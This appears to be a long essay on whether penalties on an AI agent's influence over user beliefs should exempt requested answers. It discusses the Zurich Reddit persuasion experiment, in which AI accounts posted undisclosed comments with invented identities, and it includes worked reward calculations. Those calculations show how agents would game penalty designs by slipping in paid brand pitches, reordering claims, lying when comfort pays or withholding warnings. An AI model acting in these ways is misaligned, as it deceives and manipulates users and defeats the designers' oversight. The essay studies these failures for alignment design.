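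The numbers alone aren't enough to decide such cases. If the example involved piano lessons that Bob dreads now but would come to love, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would want the AI to persist. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that changing the story while keeping the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

The rule in the last row often permits only inaction. It blocks exposure here because Bob's original self rates exposure as worse than inaction. The conspiracy theorist would object just as strongly to inaction, but his objection doesn't count under the rule because inaction is the baseline.

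The rule also gives a veto to every version of the person that the AI could bring about, including versions it doesn't intend to create. If an agent is persuasive enough to turn a user into someone who resents all medical advice, that hypothetical person can block an honest answer about alcohol. So the rule tends to permit less as an agent becomes more persuasive, even if the agent never uses that ability. A designer could count only versions that arise in legitimate ways, but would then have to specify which ways are legitimate, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

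A user's prior consent is much weaker support for an answer that changes the standards by which the user would judge it. Most factual questions avoid this problem because the answer leaves the user's priorities as they were.

### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion. Posters award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

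According to the researchers' anonymous write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment. Nobody told the posters that an AI had written the replies.

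| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI replies won deltas three to six times as often as human ones, but the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human repliers, which makes this comparison weaker than the one among the AI conditions. They also discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If deletion was related to how the discussion went, the rates could be misleading. A delta is a public acknowledgement and does not directly measure belief. Profiling the posters, perhaps the most intrusive part of the design, made no clear difference.

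The accounts also invented personal backgrounds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that one wrote as a survivor of statutory rape and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed 1,532 of the AI comments and found that 43% claimed some first-person identity. They used a language model to label the comments and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 cases.

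The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on March 17, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told members on April 26. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study as "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold". The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important, but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

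Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer said the company would make formal legal demands. The university said its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding. The researchers decided not to publish. These details come from 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, which also printed the prompt for the profiling model. The prompt falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

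The researchers argued both that posters had asked for persuasion and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. If the posters' request amounted to consent, the researchers had no need for the second argument, which is a reason for going without consent. Research ethics sometimes allows that. An ethics interview about the case in Horizons' *Point of view* accepts such a waiver for low-risk studies if no other method would work and the knowledge is worth it. But it also requires researchers to debrief participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. It further requires consent from whoever runs the community, and the Zurich team had not asked the moderators.

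The programmer Simon Willison described the AI comments as "unrequested" (Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*), although the posters had requested arguments. He seems right if they had requested arguments from other people, which the forum's rules gave them reason to expect. The speaker's identity was also part of the evidence, since "I work at a domestic violence shelter" supports a claim about domestic violence only if the speaker works there. A request can therefore specify who does the persuading as well as the subject, and a definition of scope based only on possible answers leaves out who does the persuading.

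The reaction doesn't show how much each part of the deception mattered, because the researchers combined undisclosed AI with false identities, secret profiling and a breach of the forum's rules. Many posters might have accepted arguments from an openly labelled AI with no invented past. Posters' consent also couldn't have covered every harm. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A loss of that trust would affect even people who never received an AI reply.

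Someone who opens a chatbot knows that an AI will answer but may not know whose interests it serves. If a user asks which painkiller is best and a manufacturer has secretly paid to shape the answer, the user has not agreed to that influence, even if every sentence is true and on topic. An exemption based on consent should therefore apply only if the user has an accurate idea of who is behind the answer and what interest they have in it.

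## Does it matter that the user is directing the inquiry?

Consent gives the exemption little support when someone wants to learn about an open-ended subject, because they can't know in advance what they will come to believe. But they can still direct the inquiry. A user might ask what compatibilism is, object to the reply, ask for the best argument on the other side and then end the conversation. That user has chosen the topic, the purpose and the stopping point, and the answers gave them material for their own reasoning. Their control over the inquiry is a second argument for the exemption, and it doesn't require them to have agreed to a particular conclusion.

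When an agent makes an unsolicited pitch, it chooses the subject and can continue until the user's belief changes. A user can also lose control of a conversation they started. If they ask about side effects and the agent devotes its next ten messages to one brand of painkiller, their opening question doesn't make the tenth message part of their inquiry.

An answer also has to help the user find out what they asked. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, imagine that Charles wants to know whether a shop is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed but wants him to think otherwise. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so, that it is a weekday and that nobody has mentioned a closure. All of this is true, and Charles chose the question, but Daphne has used it for her own purpose. To catch this, a designer would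 have to check the belief that the whole answer produces, as well as the truth of each sentence.

Mitchell and Douglas count something as persuasion only if the speaker intends the listener to adopt a particular view. Someone who explains a subject to a friend without caring what the friend concludes is not persuading her, even if she changes her mind. For an AI agent, the closest thing to such an intention may be what its training rewards. Training that gives an agent the same reward for a correct "yes" and a correct "no" doesn't favor either conclusion, unlike training that gives it more reward when the user buys something.

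### Tsai's argument about unasked reasons

Many philosophers treat rational persuasion as the respectful alternative to manipulation because it leaves the listener free to weigh the reasons. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), George Tsai argues that rational persuasion can still be disrespectful.

His main example, quoted and discussed in *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026), is about a father and daughter. Claire has places at several law schools and philosophy PhD programmes and a month to choose. Her father, Peter, wants her to choose law, doubts that she will consider everything she should, and is not open to changing his own mind. That same evening he shows her income statistics, placement data and testimonials about how each profession treats women, and makes clear what he wants her to conclude.

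Nothing in the example depends on Peter's evidence being false. Tsai thinks he has treated Claire paternalistically because three things are true together:

- Peter acts out of distrust in her ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good.
- He conveys that distrust to her.
- He intrudes on her deliberation, so that she cannot engage with the reasons independently and make the decision fully her own.

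Suppose Claire goes to Peter a week later and asks how many philosophy graduates find academic jobs, and he gives her the same placement data. He may still distrust her judgement, but he doesn't express that distrust by answering. She has decided to consider the figures now and to ask him for them, so he is adding them to her deliberation when she wants them. If he goes on to the income statistics and the testimonials, he is intruding again. Tsai's argument therefore supports an exemption for what the user asked about, but not for everything the agent says afterwards.

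Mitchell and Douglas extend the argument with the case of Bertha, who has just discovered an unplanned pregnancy, and Alice, an acquaintance with strong views on what she should do. They think Alice should wait to advise until Bertha asks, or at least until Bertha has had a chance to think. Advising too early can also force Bertha to deliberate before she is ready. Tsai recognized that advice can also come too late, and Mitchell and Douglas think late advice may be even more insulting, because it implies that Bertha has already chosen badly. A close friend has more licence to speak up than an acquaintance, because the friend is likely to know what Bertha values.

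Only part of Tsai's argument applies to AI. A recommender trained to increase engagement probably has no opinion of the user's competence, so it is hard to accuse it of distrust. But it can still intrude, because a person who receives a finished argument before thinking about a question loses the chance to work it out alone, whatever the motive behind the argument. That loss matters more for some beliefs than for others. Many people want to decide for themselves how to vote or whether to have a child, but few want to work out alone whether a medicine interacts with alcohol. Tsai's argument therefore gives a stronger reason to penalize unrequested arguments about choices and values than unrequested facts.

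### Replies to Tsai

Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, accepts that giving someone reasons can be objectionable but disagrees with Tsai about why. Harter thinks that when it is wrong, it is wrong because it goes against the person's will, not because it undermines the value of their life. This view would make the exemption simpler to defend, since a request is direct evidence of what someone wants. It would also mean that giving a user an argument they didn't ask for is not wrong for this reason if they would have welcomed it, and an agent can easily claim that they would have.

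Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, replies that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. One possible shortcoming, according to Galley, is that Peter expects Claire to respond to his reasons while refusing to consider hers. If that is the main problem, a designer should worry less about whether the user asked and more about whether the agent listens, though an agent can easily appear to listen without doing so. Mitchell and Douglas point out that online persuaders can reach huge audiences quickly and target them precisely, so even a minor intrusion could affect many people.

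Galley also argues that Tsai's conditions are matters of degree. Anyone who tries to persuade another person must think that person has missed something, so some distrust is unavoidable. Peter's conduct would look much better if he thought Claire had overlooked one article, offered it tentatively and was willing to hear her reply.

Galley's other argument is a greater problem for influence penalties. In Galley's example, David, a professor on his way to lecture on vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He could show her the evidence he is about to show his audience, but he says nothing because he considers her a lost cause. Galley thinks David's silence is paternalistic because he has decided on her behalf that she cannot respond to reasons. An agent that never volunteers an argument might seem to treat every user this way.

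The comparison is imperfect because Galley's objection depends on David's motive. A designer who penalizes arguments the user didn't ask for may trust users but distrust the agent. That seems reasonable when the agent's honest arguments are hard to tell apart from its manipulative ones, and it doesn't insult the user. But Rebecca would still miss the evidence, which is a real drawback of the penalty.

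### Warnings, leading questions and delegated decisions

Suppose a user mentions that they have just taken the medicine and asks which wine goes with fish. They think there is only a 0.05 probability that the medicine interacts dangerously with alcohol. The user has directed the inquiry towards wine, so a warning about the medicine would be unrequested. A warning that raised their estimate to 0.95 would shift their belief by 2.65 nats, as before. At the weight of 6 that stopped the painkiller pitch, the penalty would be almost 16, compared with a reward of 1 for an ordinary helpful answer. The agent would therefore recommend a wine without mentioning the danger.

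Tsai's argument gives little support for withholding the warning. The warning doesn't imply that the user reasons badly, since nobody can weigh a fact they don't know. Nor does it interrupt their deliberation, because they aren't deliberating about the interaction. If the AI waits for them to ask, the warning may come too late. Even if the warning were a "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that there is some reason against it, Mitchell and Douglas note that stronger reasons can justify such an act.

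Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, distinguishes considerations that remove an act's disrespect from those that only outweigh it. Fully informed consent plausibly removes it. A good cause may outweigh the disrespect in a lie, but the liar may still owe an apology. The first warning about the wine seems to need no apology, but a fifth, given to someone who has read the other four and poured a glass anyway, might need one even if the danger justifies it.

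The separate permission for serious warnings should therefore depend on how severe and urgent the harm is and how likely the user is to be unaware of it. Respect for the user's direction also suggests that the AI should be allowed to warn the user clearly, but not to persistently try to change their mind.

A leading question creates the opposite problem, because the user is directing the inquiry towards a conclusion they have already reached. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines a conversation in which a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. The user was entitled to choose the question and to stop reading, but not to decide what the evidence showed. An honest answer about the vaccine stays within the exemption, as the dreaded biopsy result does. If an assistant agreed with such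 users because it predicted that correcting them would fail, it would be treating them much as David treated Rebecca.

The question is harder when the user asks for only one side, as in "Give me the best reasons to distrust this vaccine." The user may be preparing for a debate or looking for support for a belief they will never reconsider, and the wording is the same either way. An assistant can reasonably provide the list and say briefly where the balance of evidence lies. But if every such reply were fully exempt, an agent could entrench a mistake through twenty accurate, one-sided answers. The argument from self-direction is weak here, because it values questions as part of the user's reasoning, and a user whose conclusion cannot change is doing little reasoning. It would make sense to fully exempt the statement about the balance of evidence and to reduce the exemption as one-sided replies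 accumulate.

Other users want to stop reasoning altogether, and might write, "Decide everything for me: what I eat, which job I take and how I vote." That request is itself a choice, and people sensibly leave many decisions to doctors and accountants. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2017) describes paternalists as substituting their own judgement for a person's about which goals to pursue or how to pursue them. A patient who asks a doctor to choose between two drugs usually lets the doctor decide only how to pursue the patient's goal. A user who hands over every decision has also stopped choosing goals, so the AI's answers no longer serve any inquiry of the user's.

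In what Galley calls "blunt deference", one person tells another what to believe and why, without expecting them to understand how the reason supports the conclusion. An assistant may rely on this kind of deference when a user asks it to choose a painkiller, which is harmless enough. The exemption can cover the recommendation and the user's resulting belief that this painkiller suits them. It should not extend to the user's political or moral views just because they once asked the assistant to take charge. Influence on those views needs a new request each time.

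An influence penalty also captures only part of the concern about this user. If they vote as the assistant tells them without forming any view of the candidates, their beliefs may barely change, and the penalty will be small with or without an exemption. A designer worried about such dependence needs another safeguard.

### Two professions that separate asked from unasked advice

Genetic counsellors explain inherited risks and help people decide whether to take a test or continue a pregnancy. The profession adopted a norm of non-directiveness, partly to distance itself from eugenics. Counsellors were to provide information and help clients decide without steering them. The norm protects self-directed inquiry, but it goes further than Tsai's argument because, on a strict reading, it forbids a recommendation even if the client asks for one.

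Some counselling clients ask for the counsellor's opinion, often by saying, "What would you do?" Refusing to answer can seem evasive or leave a frightened person feeling abandoned. But a direct answer carries professional authority and may reflect values the client doesn't share. A counsellor can ask what prompted the question, describe how people in similar situations have reasoned, or answer while explaining the personal values and circumstances behind the answer. An assistant could do much the same. Its opinion falls within the user's request, but the user also needs the reasons to judge whether they apply to their own situation.

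The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, which counsellors use with people who are unsure about changing a habit such as heavy drinking. The counsellors usually hope the client will change, and they try to draw out the client's own reasons for doing so. They are supposed to give advice only with the client's permission. In a common sequence, the counsellor asks what the client already knows and would like to know, offers some information, and then asks what the client makes of it.

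Under the coding manual that researchers use to rate motivational interviewing sessions, a counsellor has permission to give advice if the client asked for it, if the counsellor asked whether to offer it, or if the counsellor told the client to feel free to disregard it. An exemption modelled on this practice would need to treat these cases differently, because a client who accepts an offer of advice has not chosen the subject, and neither has a user who types "yes" to an assistant's offer.

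Asking permission first may also make advice more effective, because people sometimes resist unwanted advice (psychologists call this reactance). But whether advice works is separate from whether it is respectful. If permission makes people less resistant, it also weakens one of their defences against bad advice, so an agent with permission needs to meet a higher standard of honesty.

### What users say about being influenced

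Some people object to AI influence without being asked about it. In the PRISM survey, 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote two to five sentences on how an AI language model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale later sorted the answers by the values people mentioned. They used the label "Influential" for AI that promotes a position, tries to influence users or is biased. It was the most widely rejected trait, with 265 respondents (18%) opposing it and only 12 asking for it.

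Respondents gave two broad reasons. Some wanted to make their own decisions, which is close to the argument from self-directed inquiry. One asked AI to "leave the decision to the human". Others objected to bias but disagreed about its direction, complaining of both "woke/liberal" and "white male eurocentric" viewpoints. The 18% includes both groups, so we can't tell from it how many people would object to unsolicited persuasion from an AI they considered unbiased.

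The survey asked an open question, and most people didn't mention being influenced, so the figure also doesn't mean that the other 82% would accept it. Of the 282 who did mention it, 94% were opposed. The sample covers little of the Global South, and two people who independently coded some of the answers agreed only moderately across the whole set of values.

Other answers have conflicting implications for an influence penalty. Almost half the respondents asked for truthfulness, and 21% wanted AI to protect people from harm, which could sometimes require a warning the user didn't ask for. Some distinguished, as the exemption does, between what AI should do by default and what it may do on request. But the examples that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote are about abusive language and sounding human, so they don't show that people who dislike being influenced would accept it after asking a question.

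## How could the exemption be written into the penalty?

The exemption should cover honest answers to what the user asked, but not everything else the agent puts in the same reply. To train an agent on that distinction, a designer has to express it as a formula. The simplest formula waives the penalty for any reply to a question. A more selective one waives it only for changes to beliefs within the question's scope. A third gives each instruction an allowance equal to the influence that carrying it out would ordinarily involve.

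All of these subtract β times some amount of belief change from the task reward, but they differ in which changes count. We can test them on the medicine question by adding a digression that rewards the agent. As before, β is 2, and an honest answer earns 1 and raises the user's confidence in an interaction from 0.3 to 0.95, a change of 0.963 nats. Suppose the agent can also earn 0.5 by persuading the user that brand X is the best alternative to the medicine, which raises the user's confidence in that claim from 0.2 to 0.6. The user treats the two claims as independent, so learning about one doesn't change their confidence in the other. These numbers are illustrative.

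### Waiving the penalty for the whole reply

Let *a* be 1 if the agent's message replies to a question and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

task reward − β × (1 − *a*) × total belief change

The honest answer scores 1 and silence scores 0, so the agent answers. But adding the pitch raises the score to 1.5, because the penalty on the entire reply is zero. Raising β doesn't change this, since the formula multiplies it by zero.

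The waiver also gives the agent a reason to delay persuasion until the user asks a question. If it brings up brand X unprompted, it gains 0.5 but incurs a penalty of about 0.76, so it doesn't mention the brand. Once the user asks about anything, even tomorrow's weather, it can add the pitch to its reply without penalty.

Reducing the penalty on replies instead of removing it fails for the same reason as lowering the weight. The answer is worth giving only if the effective weight is below about 1.04, but blocking this pitch requires a weight above about 1.31.

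This design is attractive because it needs only a way to recognize questions, with no model of what the user believes. That may be enough for a reference tool whose reward doesn't depend on what its users conclude, but the design is a poor choice for an agent whose owner sells something.

### Waiving it only within the scope of the question

A reply can move the user's confidence between the cells of their question, which is what they asked for, or change what they believe within a cell. KL divergence splits exactly into two terms, one for each kind of change.

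Call the user's beliefs before the reply *P* and their beliefs afterwards *Q*. Each possibility *w* lies in one cell *c*, and its probability is the probability of the cell times the probability of *w* given that cell. This holds both before and after the reply, so

ln(*Q*(*w*) / *P*(*w*)) = ln(*Q*(*c*) / *P*(*c*)) + ln(*Q*(*w* | *c*) / *P*(*w* | *c*))

The KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side over all the possibilities, weighted by the user's new beliefs. Averaging the right-hand side in the same way gives the chain rule:

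total change = change over the cells + average change within the cells

The average within the cells gives each cell its new probability as a weight. The scoped exemption drops the change over the cells and penalizes the rest:

task reward − β × average change within the cells

The medicine example again has two cells with two possibilities in each.

| Possibility | Before | After the answer alone | After the answer and the pitch |
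|---|---|---|---|
| Interacts, brand X is best | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Interacts, brand X isn't best | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Doesn't interact, brand X is best | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Doesn't interact, brand X isn't best | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

At the start, the probabilities within each cell are in the ratio 1 to 4. The plain answer moves a lot of probability from the lower cell to the upper one but leaves both ratios at 1 to 4, so the agent receives no penalty. The pitch changes both ratios to 3 to 2.

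With the pitch, the total change is about 1.35 nats. About 0.96 of that is change over the cells, which is exempt. The remaining 0.38 is change within them, and a weight of 2 makes the penalty on that 0.76. The pitch adds 0.5 to the agent's score and the penalty subtracts 0.76, so the score falls from 1 to 0.74 and the agent does better without the pitch. Any weight above 1.31 has this effect, and the designer can raise the weight without limit and not discourage the plain answer.

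Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, moves belief between cells and leaves the proportions within them unchanged. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, point out that this is practical because someone who has settled the new probabilities of the cells can calculate all the others. Given how far the answer moved the user on the question, a designer can use Jeffrey's rule to predict what the user would now believe about everything else if the reply had done nothing more. The designer can then check the user's actual beliefs against that prediction.

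*Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) describes the result of Jeffrey's rule as the distribution with the required cell probabilities that is closest to the old one by KL divergence. The chain rule splits this divergence into a change over the cells, which the required probabilities fix, and a change within them, which Jeffrey's rule keeps at zero. So the scoped exemption covers the least belief change that could have delivered the answer, and the penalty applies to any excess.

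This formula doesn't penalize side effects such as the user's loss of trust in their doctor. Suppose the user is 0.4 confident that the doctor is careful if the medicine interacts and 0.9 confident if it doesn't. Their overall confidence in the doctor is 0.75 before the answer and about 0.43 after it. A simpler scheme that tracked the user's opinion of the doctor separately would count this as about 0.24 nats of unrequested influence, while the chain rule counts it as zero. If the agent added that any competent doctor would have mentioned the interaction, that remark would lower the 0.4, and the formula would penalize the change.

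### Lies, explanations and the order of claims

The scoped formula contains no condition on truth, so it doesn't penalize the agent for the false reassurance about alcohol. If users reward comforting answers even slightly more than accurate ones, the agent will learn to give comforting answers.

Withdrawing the exemption from false answers helps only a little. The reassurance changes the user's belief by just 0.20 nats, for a penalty of 0.40 at a weight of 2, so an agent would still lie whenever comforting the user brought over 0.40 more reward than telling the truth. Truthfulness therefore needs its own condition, whose strength doesn't depend on how far the belief moved. One candidate is Kanwal and Tran's rule that expected error must not increase. Another is a fixed penalty for each false claim, though someone would still have to check the claims.

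An answer can be correct and on topic but still mislead by exaggerating. For example, the evidence might support 0.8 confidence that an interaction exists, but the agent leaves the user at 0.99. To catch this, a designer could compare the user's final confidence with the confidence the evidence supports, instead of only checking whether "yes" is the right answer.

Good explanations create the opposite difficulty, because they also change beliefs within the cells. Suppose the agent explains that the medicine is a sedative and that alcohol strengthens its effect. The user's probability that the medicine is a sedative, given that it interacts with alcohol, rises from 0.25 to 0.9. Even if the explanation changes nothing in the other cell, that is about 0.90 nats of change within the cells, so the agent receives a penalty of 1.81, whereas a bare "yes" would receive none.

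This may be the worst flaw in the scoped exemption. The original penalty rewarded silence, but the scoped version rewards answers without reasons, because evidence tends to change beliefs the user didn't ask about. An agent trained on it would try to get users to take its word for things, and users would find it harder to notice when the agent was wrong.

The obvious fix is to read the question more broadly, as "How does it interact, if at all?", which adds the possible mechanisms to the partition. The explanation then moves belief between cells and becomes exempt, while brand X stays outside the question. This probably works for a closed question like this one. But the agent shouldn't decide how broadly to read a question, because an agent paid to promote brand X would have a reason to read every medical question as including "and what should I take instead?"

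The order of the claims matters too. Suppose that before answering, the agent remarks that if the medicine does interact, brand X is the best alternative. This raises the user's confidence in the brand from 0.2 to 0.6, but only on the assumption that the medicine interacts, which the user gives a probability of 0.3. The change is about 0.11 nats, and the penalty is 0.23. The agent then gives the honest answer without penalty. The user ends up 0.58 confident in brand X, almost as confident as after the direct pitch. If the agent had made both claims in a single reply, the penalty would have been 0.73, which is more than it gains from the pitch. Splitting them up brings the penalty below that gain.

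A designer can prevent this by comparing the end of the exchange with its beginning, so that the order doesn't affect the penalty. The agent then has no reason to talk the user out of its honest answer later, because the answer isn't penalized. It would still gain by undoing a pitch after benefiting from it, but that would do the user much less harm.

All these calculations assume that somebody knows the user's beliefs, including what they would believe if the medicine interacted. A model would have to predict these beliefs, and no model can track every belief a person holds. A designer could monitor a short list of beliefs that the agent or its owner has an interest in, such as opinions of brands, candidates and the developer, but beliefs missing from the list would have no protection.

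### Giving each instruction an allowance

Reading a question more generously doesn't help when the user can't say what the possible answers are. In a comment exchange under Max Harms's post on corrigibility, a reader proposed that an instruction such as "Teach me about philosophy" might set its own budget for how much the AI may influence the user. The reader wanted to avoid both a tutor that goes out of its way to keep the student from ever changing their mind and one that steers the student with subtly chosen explanations and framing. A good tutor would have about as much influence as people ordinarily have when they teach philosophy.

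The reader suggested that the AI compare simple ways of carrying out the instruction and avoid those with unusually large effects on the person's values. It should also ask if it finds itself considering much more or much less influence than the person seems to want. Applied to beliefs, the budget can be written as

task reward − β × max(0, total belief change − allowance)

so the agent pays only for influence beyond the allowance. Penalizing any difference from the allowance, in either direction, would be a mistake. A student who heard every argument and kept their opinion would then cost the tutor points, and the tutor would have a reason to keep pushing.

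Harms called the idea interesting but worried that a propagandist might give resources to any AI that brainwashes its principals into holding certain values. An AI told to teach philosophy has an influence budget, and it could use that budget to instill the propagandist's values in exchange for the resources. Its total influence would be no larger than in an ordinary lesson.

The reader agreed and revised the proposal to say that the way the AI exercises its influence, as well as the amount, should be unsurprising given the task. The reader also thought that an agent with enough freedom to consider such a trade probably had too much, but wasn't sure that the agent should simply refuse the propagandist. It could pass the offer on to the person, who might welcome it, as someone might be glad to hear that their insurance company would pay them to stop smoking.

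The pitch for Brand X can serve as the propaganda in this example. Suppose an ordinary reply to the medicine question includes the explanation about sedatives, so the allowance is 0.96 + 0.90, or about 1.87 nats, and suppose users value the explanation at an extra 0.2. An agent that replaces the explanation with the pitch uses only 1.35 nats, well within the allowance.

The last column of the table shows one way to include the manner of influence. It gives each belief an allowance based on how far an ordinary reply would move that belief. Since an ordinary reply doesn't mention brand X, the allowance for beliefs about the brand is zero. The scoped exemption here uses the strict reading of the question, which leaves out mechanisms.

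| Reply | Whole-reply waiver | Scoped exemption | One total allowance | Separate allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer and explanation | 1.20 | −0.61 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Answer and pitch | 1.50 | 0.74 | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| Answer, explanation and pitch | 1.70 | −0.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| False reassurance, if it earns 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent picks the reply that scores highest in whichever column it is trained on. Under the whole-reply waiver, it includes everything. Under the scoped exemption, it gives the answer with no explanation, and with one total allowance, it replaces the explanation with the pitch. Only with separate allowances does it answer and explain without adding the pitch. None of the columns penalizes the lie, so all of them need the separate condition on truth.

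Separate allowances can also reproduce the other designs. An unlimited allowance for every belief gives the whole-reply waiver. The scoped exemption corresponds to an unlimited allowance for movement between cells and no allowance for movement within them. So a designer could use the scoped exemption for closed questions and finite allowances for lessons and advice.

But the allowance has to fit the particular user. A user who starts out 0.05 confident that the medicine interacts needs 2.65 nats of change to reach 0.95. If the designer gave everyone the 0.96 nats that suit a user starting at 0.3, a plain answer to this user would incur a penalty of 3.37, and the agent would stay silent. The allowance should therefore equal the effect that an ordinary reply would have on someone with this user's beliefs, so the designer again has to estimate what people believe.

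### What counts as ordinary influence?

A designer could estimate ordinary influence by having a reference model with no stake in what the user concludes write a few hundred replies to the same instruction, then predicting how each reply would change the user's beliefs. The allowance for each belief could be the 90th percentile of the predicted changes. Training would then discourage the agent from influencing the user more than the reference model usually does.

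Two replies can produce the same beliefs by different means, though, such as evidence and flattery, so the designer could also penalize replies that the reference model would be very unlikely to write. Developers already use such a penalty when they train language models by reinforcement learning, mainly to stop the text from degenerating. But it controls influence only roughly, because an unusually clear explanation may be as improbable as an unusually sly one, and a single invented figure can mislead the user without making a reply look odd.

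Another problem in the philosophy tutor case is that KL divergence measures the size of a change in belief but not its direction. A fair course on free will might move some students towards compatibilism and others away from it. A tutor with an agenda could move every student towards it by the same amount without any student's change exceeding the allowance. The bias would be visible only when many students were compared.

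Influence can also be ordinary without being legitimate. If the reference model favours a political party, an agent with the same slant will stay within its allowance. If designers keep updating the reference from recent conversations, a slant that spreads widely enough will come to count as ordinary. An outside standard for how opinions ought to change would avoid this.

Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) attempt to supply such a standard in *DeliberationBench*. They propose that an AI's influence on a user should resemble the influence of a deliberative poll on the same topic. They share the concern behind the exemption, and their companion essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, warns that rewarding models for leaving users' views unchanged might lead the models to keep people from changing their minds even when those people want to.

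In a deliberative poll, randomly sampled citizens give their views on some policy proposals, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their views again. People who disagree about tax policy might still agree that this is a fair way for someone to change their mind about it, so nobody has to decide in advance which opinions an AI should encourage.

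Hewitt and colleagues took the results of four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals on subjects such as voting, energy, taxes and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans to each talk with one of six models that were popular in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants, chosen at random, discussed a topic from the polls. The rest talked about travel, as a control group.

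About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, both on questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and on questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association, which suggests that the shifts came from discussing the topic rather than just from using a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects.

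The polls had brought participants' opinions closer together, but opinions spread out slightly after the conversations, with the standard deviation rising by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. This finding is tentative because the increase was not clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and didn't measurably change in the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

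A result like this can reveal a slant that no single conversation would show, but it can't be used to set the size of an allowance. The main test is whether opinions on different proposals shifted in the same direction as in the polls, and a model that moved everyone three times as far could pass it just as easily. Group averages also don't indicate how much one person should change their mind after one question. The polls cover policy, so they don't help with the medicine question and help only a little with the one about free will.

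Polls also become outdated. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed in the few years since the last poll. Both the polls and the experiment were American. Experts also had to choose what went into the briefing materials. A model might do better than a poll by giving people information that would have moved the poll's participants the other way. It would be wrong to penalize the model for that.

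The benchmark's creators don't intend it as a training target, and Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. An agent rewarded for reproducing poll results would have an incentive to use such arguments. It seems better to use the polls as an audit than to include them in the training objective. A designer could train the agent with allowances based on sampled replies, then check on a few dozen policy questions whether its users' opinions change the way people's opinions do after deliberation. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and consider a difference especially worrying if it benefits the company that made the model.

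## How much can an answer to a genuine question sway someone?

Exempting requested belief change is a much larger concession if answers sway people as strongly as unsolicited persuasion does than if they sway people only mildly. A researcher could test this by giving the same message to people who had asked for it and people who hadn't, then comparing how far their beliefs moved. This is hard to do well because a researcher can't make someone want to know the answer to an assigned question. Research on the subject is also divided. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (2023) found that behavioural researchers mostly study how people use advice, while organizational researchers mostly study how people seek it.

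Most experiments on AI influence give participants a question to ask. The results are better evidence about real requests when the task is closer to asking a question because one wants the answer.

### Do people rely more on advice they asked for?

At work, people seem to be swayed more by advice they asked for. In *How employees react to unsolicited and solicited advice in the workplace*, Landis, Fisher and Menges (2021) mapped who advised whom in an organization and collected daily reports from employees over two working weeks. They also ran an experiment that varied whether the advice was requested and whether it came from a friend or a coworker. Employees tended to suspect that unsolicited advice was self-serving and to believe that requested advice was meant to help, and these impressions affected how much they used the advice and learned from it.

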